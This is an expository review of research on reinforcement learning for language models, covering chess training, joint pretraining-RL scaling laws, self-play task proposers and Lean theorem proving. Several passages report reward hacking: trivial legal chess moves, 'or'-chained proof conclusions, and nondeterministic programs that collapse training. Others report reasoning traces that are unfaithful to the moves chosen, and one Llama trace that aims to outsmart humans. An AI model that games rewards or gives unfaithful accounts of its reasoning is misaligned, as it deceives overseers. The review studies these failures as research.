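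Hwang and colleagues then tested what the untrained models knew about chess. Given a position and one to five legal moves, the model had to write down the resulting position. All six models, including versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 0%. This test may be harder than it sounds, because the answer had to describe the whole board in a compact notation. However, when asked to pick the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions were right only 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

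The team's explanation is that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining and that reinforcement learning alone could not make up for it. The tests fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary how much chess the models knew, so it can't rule out other causes.

### Teaching chess before reinforcement learning

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on several kinds of chess data to teach it the game before applying reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model made a legal move only 8% of the time when shown a board without a list of legal moves.

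Two kinds of data worked best. One, Best Move, gives only the best move in a position. The other, Best Line, gives the best continuation for the next four to six moves, counting both players' moves, followed by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. Neither includes any explanation in words.

Training on examples that described a tree search in English gave worse results, even though the examples contained no factual errors. A program had generated them from Stockfish's analysis using stock phrases, which a model can memorize. After a small Qwen model had trained on this text, it gave 71% of the tokens in unseen examples a probability above 0.995, compared with 24% for Best Line, so it had little left to learn from most of the text.

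For the final runs, the team used 60 million tokens of either Best Move or Best Line data, each mixed with smaller amounts of the other material. A third model trained on both sets in turn. The table shows each model before and after reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning data | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves (1 is best, 0 worst) | Reasoning quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Move | 55 → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 5.0 → 2.2 |
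| Best Line | 52 → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Both in turn | 54 → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b judged the quality of the reasoning. Its score averages three grades, including one for faithfulness, which measures whether the chosen move follows from the reasoning. The Best Move model played well, but its reasoning often had little to do with the move it chose. In one case the reasoning considered moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, but the model then played a move that the reasoning had never mentioned.

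With only one main dataset, the team therefore had to trade playing strength against faithful reasoning. Training on both datasets gave the strongest play and kept most of the faithfulness, though it took twice as much fine-tuning data. The Best Move result also shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model without making its visible reasoning a better guide to its decisions. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had already selected a move and that its reasoning was an attempt to justify it.

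Reinforcement learning did make the reasoning more accurate in another way. The share of moves mentioned in the three models' traces that were legal rose from about 48% to between 83% and 90%, although no reward depended on whether these moves were legal.

The model could also exploit the reward in these experiments. In a smaller run that trained only on choosing a move, the share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but their average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52. More than half of the model's moves pushed a pawn at the edge of the board or shifted the king or a rook slightly. Such moves are usually legal, so the model could raise its reward without understanding the position. Adding other tasks, such as listing a piece's legal moves, reduced this problem.

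The strongest model's legal moves ranked higher on average than those of gpt-oss-120b (0.83 against 0.66). But it succeeded on only 14.8% of unusual checkmate positions outside its training tasks, while gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 78.3%. It also played poorly in full games against o3, perhaps because its training had emphasized positions from the middle and end of the game. All of these experiments started from the same Qwen model.

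#### Full games in ChessArena

In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played more than 800 full games. None beat Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human amateur. The best language model, o3, was rated 1948, compared with 2220 for Maia-1100. These ratings apply only within the competition, where a player that chose legal moves at random was rated 1524. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe current systems.

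The team also trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose initial rating of 1335 was below the random player's. Supervised fine-tuning on chess discussions and on selected games from the competition raised the rating to 1612. GRPO with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis raised it to 1776, although this estimate rests on only 16 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 1593 to 1959.

Much of this ability depended on a list of legal moves in the prompt. With the list, the trained model chose one of Stockfish's top three moves in 40% of positions. Without it, the model did so in 20%, not far above the 15% achieved by choosing legal moves at random. Liu and colleagues also report that chess training improved the model's scores in programming, mathematics and logic. But the fine-tuning data included reasoning written by other language models during the competition, so some of the gain may have come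 from imitating stronger models.

### Varying the amount of pretraining

Fine-tuning helps, but these studies all used general language models, whose exposure to chess in pretraining is unknown. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by pretraining their own models only on chess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. They used no English and had a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Each move took four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check.

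The team then fine-tuned the models to write a reasoning trace before answering. Each trace contained several possible continuations of the game generated by one of the pretrained models, and Stockfish chose the best one as the answer. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on answers alone gave better single-attempt accuracy, but traces gave the larger models a higher pass@16. All the reinforcement learning runs used traces, so the study doesn't show whether the traces were still worth the extra tokens after reinforcement learning.

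For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO with 256 puzzles per step and 8 rollouts per puzzle. A rollout received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The team made 36 runs, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. They tested the resulting models on other puzzles at several difficulty levels.

Pretraining greatly affected the performance ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained for long enough to fit an S-curve to their performance. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. These models were the same size and had the same fine-tuning and rewards, so the comparison is much better evidence for Hwang and colleagues' explanation than their own tests could provide.

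It also suggests that these models were limited more by their knowledge than by the reward. Hwang and colleagues used a graded reward from a very accurate network, yet their models stalled at 30%. Shen and colleagues used a plain right-or-wrong reward, and more pretraining nearly quadrupled the ceiling. A graded reward is most useful when the model would otherwise almost never succeed, as with two of Hwang and colleagues' three models.

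### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues' S-curve treats the pretrained model as fixed. Shen and colleagues wanted a formula that also predicts how the result changes with pretraining. They found that the pass rate after reinforcement learning is approximately

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C/Cref).

C is the RL compute and Cref is a reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. N is the number of parameters, and T here is the number of pretraining tokens. L is the pretraining loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of human games the model had not seen, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A lower loss means better predictions.

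The first term, f(L), is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The team's fit for puzzles of intermediate difficulty is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L).

The function is steep, so a small improvement in predicting human moves goes with a large improvement in solving puzzles. Since a move has four tokens, a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−4L) for the move the human played:

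| Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the human's move | Pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 14% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

More pretraining can't lower the loss forever, because human players are partly unpredictable. The lowest possible loss is an estimated 0.412, which would give a pass rate of 68% at the same RL compute.

The second term describes how fast the model learns. Its slope, g, is the gain in pass rate from ten times more RL compute, and it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Across refits of the law that each left out one model size, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to this gain, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. A model with more pretraining therefore starts reinforcement learning at a higher level and gains more from each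 increase in compute.

#### How far the law can be trusted

The law is log-linear in RL compute, so it can't hold indefinitely. Shen and colleagues derived it as an approximation to one part of an S-curve. With the symbols used earlier for Khatri and colleagues' law, the slope of an S-curve per tenfold increase in compute is

B × ln(10) × (R − R0)/(A − R0) × (A − R).

The slope is small at the start of training, when R is close to R0, and again near the ceiling A. For the first recipe in the earlier worked example (R0 = 0.3, A = 0.6, B = 1), the slope falls from 17 percentage points when the model has made half of its gain to 6 points when it has made nine tenths.

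The fitted slope therefore depends on how far along its curve each run was. On the easiest puzzles, the best-pretrained models soon approached their ceilings and had low slopes, so the team fitted the law to harder puzzles. Weakly pretrained models may still have been in the slow early part of the curve, which could also have lowered their slopes. Some of the link between pretraining tokens and slope could come from this early slowness rather than from a lasting difference in how fast the models learn.

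The predictions were accurate within the range of the experiments. The team left out one run at a time and predicted its pass rates from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when only the model's size and number of pretraining tokens were known, and 1.0 point when its measured pretraining loss was available. The typical error rose to 4.8 points when the team predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models.

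### How to divide the compute

The same experiments show how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With more pretraining, a model is better when reinforcement learning begins, but less compute remains for learning from rewards. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at a small total budget to 32% at a large one.

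Shen and colleagues then used the joint law to estimate the best split for budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, letting the model's size vary. The estimated share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. The predicted score changes little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

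The share rises because each further tenfold increase in pretraining improves the loss less as the loss approaches its minimum. In the fitted law, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount for a given model, and that amount is larger when the model has seen more pretraining data.

These percentages are shares of FLOP, not of processor time. The team reports that 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length of 3,072 tokens, the run would have needed only about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the processors worked at about 1% of their peak speed, as slow as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. A developer who pays by the hour would therefore want to buy fewer FLOP of reinforcement learning than the law implies.

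The result falls between R1-Zero's very small share and the equal budgets of Pope's rule of thumb. But the largest budget in Shen and colleagues' calculation is about 1/3,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, and they warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models.

The best split also depends on the goal. Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but for all but the smallest model, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining would often have been a better use of the compute if the goal was to solve as many puzzles as possible within 16 attempts.

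### Rare moves and wrong moves

The flat pass@16 resembles the results that led Yue and colleagues to argue that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. Researchers can check this claim more directly in chess because they can compute the model's probability for every legal move. Shen and colleagues computed these probabilities for a 50-million-parameter model over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle.

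The first hypothesis tested was that training only sharpens the model's preferences, making each new probability proportional to the old one raised to a power α above 1. Under this hypothesis, a less likely move could never overtake a more likely one. The best fit after 750 steps had α = 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities.

The effect of training depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often reinforced an incorrect top choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

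One of the hardest puzzles shows both effects. The pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the correct move almost none. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

Pass@16 can stay almost unchanged when a model improves on some hard puzzles and gets worse on others, even though its choices have changed a good deal. The finding is evidence against simple sharpening, but it doesn't show that the model found moves it could not find before. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 8 rollouts 28% of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

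During training, the models considered more and better alternatives in their reasoning traces, but they didn't look further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained a correct line four moves deep. The models also had to predict the opponent's replies in their traces. Replacing those predictions with the actual replies improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

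### A check in mathematics

Chess has a tiny vocabulary and exact rules, so the joint law might not apply to ordinary language. To test this, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical web text. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on 24,900 problems.

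The pattern was similar. Versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the gain from ten times more RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The chess results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess. However, the experiment used only one model size, so it can't test the effect of the number of parameters, and the team did not use it to calculate the best split of compute. It also doesn't show whether the pattern continues in models hundreds of times larger.

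### How this differs from AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning from self-play, and none of these studies trains a language model that way. Their puzzles come from a fixed collection with a known solution for each position. The models in ChessArena did play one another, but ChessArena used those games to rate the models and to collect examples for supervised fine-tuning.

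The language models also lacked AlphaZero's search. A reasoning trace slightly resembles a search, but the model itself has to track the board and judge each line without a separate value estimate. Hwang and colleagues' graded reward came closer to AlphaZero's training targets because it could rank wrong moves, but it covered only the moves that the model tried.

Unlike AlphaZero, all the language models learned from people or from Stockfish before or during reinforcement learning. This preparation mattered in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where reinforcement learning brought limited gains to weakly pretrained models.

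AlphaZero also trained on far more experience. It searched roughly 4 billion positions over 44 million games, while Shen and colleagues' longest runs produced about 10 million rollouts and each of Dionisopoulos and colleagues' final runs produced about 131,000. Those final runs took about 500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. If that figure covers all three models, 4 billion rollouts at the same rate would take about 5 million hours, while AlphaZero's chess training would take an estimated 2,800 hours on similar hardware.

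## Language models that set their own problems, and formal proof

A fixed set of problems gets easier as a language model learns, whereas AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Since 2025 researchers have tried to remove this limit by having models write their own problems. The model acts as both a proposer, which invents problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Keeping the problems useful has proved harder than checking the answers.

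### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to both set and solve programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from a description and a few examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to obtain the correct output and check the solver's answer.

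The interpreter also filters the proposals, keeping only programs that run without errors, use no forbidden packages and give the same output when run twice. To encourage variety, the prompt includes six earlier tasks and an instruction to propose a different one. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's success rate over eight attempts:

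reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

In one task the model proposed, the solver has to find an input that makes a program return 1. The program searches a list for neighboring numbers that add up to a target. The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts and 0.125 if it succeeds in 7. If the solver always fails or always succeeds, the reward is 0.

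Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives most to a task with a single success. The small number of attempts corrects for this, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts at a very hard task. If its true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

The proposer's expected reward peaks at 0.65, at a success rate of about 0.26. It falls to 0.50 at a success rate of 0.5 and to 0.07 at 0.01. The best tasks for the proposer are therefore a little harder than those on which a right-or-wrong reward is most informative.

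The team tested the trained models on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which it had used for training:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2% | 27.5 → 38.4% | 39.8 → 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9% | 18.8 → 26.5% | 35.0 → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6% | 23.9 → 39.1% | 40.2 → 50.4% |
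| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6% | 20.2 → 43.0% | 40.1 → 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6% | 3.4 → 6.8% | 16.0 → 19.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model trained with Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model that other teams had trained on human-selected problems. Training only on code raised its mathematics score by 15.2 points. Six models trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, but four of them started from Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, which already scored 37.0%. Absolute Zero's gain was still much larger than the 3.6 and 4.6 points gained by the two that started from the same Coder model.

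It is less certain how much of this is new reasoning ability. Qwen2.5 models can improve greatly at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, and Absolute Zero raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter base model only to the level of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version (46.8% against 46.7%). The Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 gained from training on human-selected problems.

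Learning to propose tasks also contributed relatively little. When the team trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 45.4% and kept four fifths of the full gain. Removing the earlier tasks from the prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8%.

The training run used little compute. Each of its 500 steps involved up to 192 proposals, 192 solutions and 1,536 further attempts made only to measure the proposals' difficulty, for a total of at most 960,000 responses. Even if every response had reached the limit of about 8,100 tokens, the run would have taken less than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the prompts. That bound is about a thirtieth of the lower estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

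The Llama model generated one reasoning trace in which the stated aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that chooses its own tasks still needs human oversight.

### Harder problems, but the same limits

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined how Absolute Zero changes the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models. The trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts per problem and slightly worse with many. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary reinforcement learning, but here the loss at many attempts was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve coverage better than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but there was no sign that it increased it.

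Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions that have zero probability under the base model. No text has exactly zero probability, so the measured curves are better evidence.

The proposer learned to write harder tasks. On tasks from later in training, the solver succeeded less often and wrote longer answers. The model's output became less varied, as usually happens in reinforcement learning, and this happened faster when training updated both the proposer and the solver than when it updated only the solver. This is a particular problem here because a proposer with less varied output supplies fewer new tasks.

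A natural improvement would be to aim for the most informative success rate, 50%. R-Zero, another system from 2025, in which a challenger writes questions for a solver without any human problems to start from, uses a reward of this kind:

reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The two formulas rank tasks quite differently:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | Reward aimed at 50% |
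|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

When Chae and colleagues put R-Zero's reward, which favors a 50% success rate, into Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's gains came from its other components. The result is less surprising because Absolute Zero's own reward already favors a success rate near 26%, where a rollout yields about 0.8 bits, so choosing difficulty better could add little.

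### Games between copies of a model

A language model can also play games against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model writes its reasoning before each move. When the game ends, one player's reward is the negative of the other's, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

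The two sides of a game may have unequal chances of winning, which would distort the update. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. A win then has an advantage of 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, who had the harder task. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing reasoning after about 200 steps, and their gains outside the games disappeared.

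Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each on eight Nvidia H100 processors. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the score to 43.4%, and fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by the much larger Qwen3-32B raised it to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well, because the model learned to exploit patterns in that opponent's play.

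Liu and colleagues found habits in the reasoning traces that are useful for both poker and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. Part of the gain in mathematics may simply come from learning to finish and format answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already learned to answer questions, gained only 2.0 points. However, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved, although it could already reason at length.

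In these games, the opponent can't keep getting stronger for as long as it did when AlphaZero learned chess. Perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the opponent soon stops getting harder to beat. Harder games would challenge the model for longer, but what it learns from them may be less and less relevant to mathematics.

### When the answers drift from the truth

A proposer and solver need a correct answer for every new problem. Some of the 2026 systems use other tools in place of Absolute Zero's interpreter. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions that the model writes using an external search environment. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the model writes optimization problems and the code to solve them, and a verification step obtains the answer.

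If no such tool is available, a developer can reward each answer by the share of the solver's attempts that agree with it. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and 4 give the right one. The wrong answers get 0.75 and the right ones 0.25. In GRPO, this gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.58 and the right ones −1.73, so the update pushes the model away from the right answer. Once all 16 attempts agree on the wrong answer, every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero and there is no signal to correct the error.

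Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested when this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to propose programs and predict their outputs, and rewarded the solver either for matching the interpreter or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer's reward, which rose as the solver failed more often, used either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The untrained model was right on 14% of the test problems. After training, it scored:

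| Solver's reward | Answer used for the proposer's reward | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Interpreter | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Proposer's claim | 67% | 0.7% |

Even rewards based on agreement worked nearly as well as true ones with the filter, but every run collapsed without it. In the runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps, but almost none of their answers were right. The runs that used the interpreter failed because the proposer began to write programs whose output changed between executions, for example because it depended on the order of a set. These programs had no single correct answer.

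To separate the two causes, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language in which every valid program returns exactly one whole number. Without the filter, true rewards no longer led to a collapse, and accuracy stayed near its initial 53%. Rewards for agreement still lowered accuracy, to 38% in one run and 18% in the other.

Small leaks in the filter are hard to detect from test accuracy alone. When the filter admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, although the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter admitted 20% of these programs, but it was 0.4% when the filter admitted 40%. A model trained on a fixed set of problems can often learn despite a large share of wrong rewards, but in self-play the bad problems also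 influence what the proposer writes next, so errors accumulate.

Even the stable runs stalled. In the run with true rewards and a filter, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440 as the solver trained on stored problems, then barely improved. Late in the stable run that used only agreement and the proposer's claims, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool. Loosening the filter did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

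### Formal proof

Mathematical proof comes closer to AlphaZero's conditions when the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The proof is code, and Lean's compiler accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. The proposer only has to write a statement, without knowing whether or how anyone can prove it.

The Lean compiler can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) drew 5,000 problems from a collection automatically translated into Lean. They had already discarded statements whose negation a prover could prove, but another language model judged a third of the 5,000 to be unprovable as written.

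AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad-level proofs, described in *Nature* in 2025, uses formal proof for a kind of self-play on the test problem. When it faces a hard problem, it continues reinforcement learning on variants of that problem, written by a Gemini model that stays fixed during training. The prover can learn from the variants it solves even if it has not yet solved the original.

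Bailey and colleagues compared a fixed proposer of this kind with one that learns. Their solver and proposer both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained for Lean with large-scale reinforcement learning. They aimed to solve as many as possible of the 3,323 problems left after the screening. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every problem. For each problem the solver had never solved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one, and the solver attempted that eight times too.

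#### Keeping the practice problems useful

A problem can be suitably difficult and still teach nothing that helps with the target. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each practice problem for relevance (0 to 5), complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant assumptions (0 or 1). The Guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

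but it is 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is this score times 1 − s, where s is again the solver's success rate. Problems that the solver never solves, and the easiest 30% in each round, earn nothing.

Suppose a practice problem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions, and the solver proves it in 2 of 8 attempts. The Guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. If the proposer had joined several unrelated claims with "or", the complexity would be at least 3 and the reward would be 0, even if the difficulty suited the solver well.

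When the team removed the Guide, the proposer wrote problems whose conclusions were long chains of claims joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually had such a conclusion, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of these practice problems than before, but it solved fewer of the target problems.

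Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for about 8 million attempts and more than 6 billion tokens, far longer than earlier studies. The problems degenerated on a large scale only after about 4 million attempts, which helps explain why this had not appeared in shorter experiments. They fitted the same kind of S-curve as Khatri and colleagues to the share of problems solved at least once, and the fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Ceilings fitted to random subsets of the data varied by about 1.1%, so the evidence that the Guide helps also depends on its steady lead during the run.

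Showing the proposer an unsolved problem mattered much more. Without either an unsolved problem to work from or the Guide, the proposer still produced many difficult problems that Lean could check, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems. A fixed proposer, as in AlphaProof, beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than a proposer that learned, with or without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed proposer wrote and ran out of new ones.

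The algorithm used to train the solver could also stop the proposer from learning. CISPO, which reached a high performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performed worst of the three algorithms here. It made the solver's eight attempts at a problem so similar that they usually all succeeded or all failed, and the proposer earned no reward in either case. A simpler method that trained only on correct proofs of problems the solver solved at most half the time kept the attempts varied enough for both the solver and the proposer to improve.

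### What exact checking buys

The full method had a 7% higher ceiling than the best run of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it passed that run's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 problems in 4 million attempts, and self-play solved about 130 of them (nearly 10%) in 8 million. This comparison slightly favors self-play, because the team chose problems that the other method had failed to solve and gave self-play twice as many attempts. But ordinary reinforcement learning was already leveling off, so doubling its attempts would probably have added little.

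After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four attempts at each, but it used about ten times as much compute on them. Generating the 6 billion tokens of the whole run took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting training updates. If the larger prover uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, four proofs of up to 8,192 tokens for every problem would take at most 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer who already had the large model could have used the extra compute for more attempts, and the comparison doesn't show which model would then have solved more.

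Checking the proofs also takes resources that a FLOP count leaves out. The team used up to 64 GPUs to write proofs and up to 128 jobs, each with 33 CPU threads, to check them. Lean could run for up to 200 seconds on each proof. The checks ran while the solver was still writing other proofs, so they may not have slowed the run much.

Including updates, the run took at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3% of the arithmetic in AlphaZero's chess training. However, it started from a specialized prover and improved results on a few thousand mathematics problems from school to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues also note that the strongest provers combine language models with elaborate search and agent software, while theirs writes each proof in one go, so its compute is a poor guide to what a leading system needs.

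An exact checker thus made additional compute worthwhile after ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled, but only when combined with practice problems that led towards the targets. AlphaZero did not need to select problems for relevance, because any weakness its opponent exploited was by definition a weakness at chess, whereas a proof problem can expose a weakness unrelated to the target theorem. Even with the Guide, the fitted curve levels off with about 1,100 of the 3,323 problems unsolved, although some of those may be mistranslated statements that nobody could prove. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide will also have to learn for harder problems, since what makes a practice problem useful changes as the solver improves.
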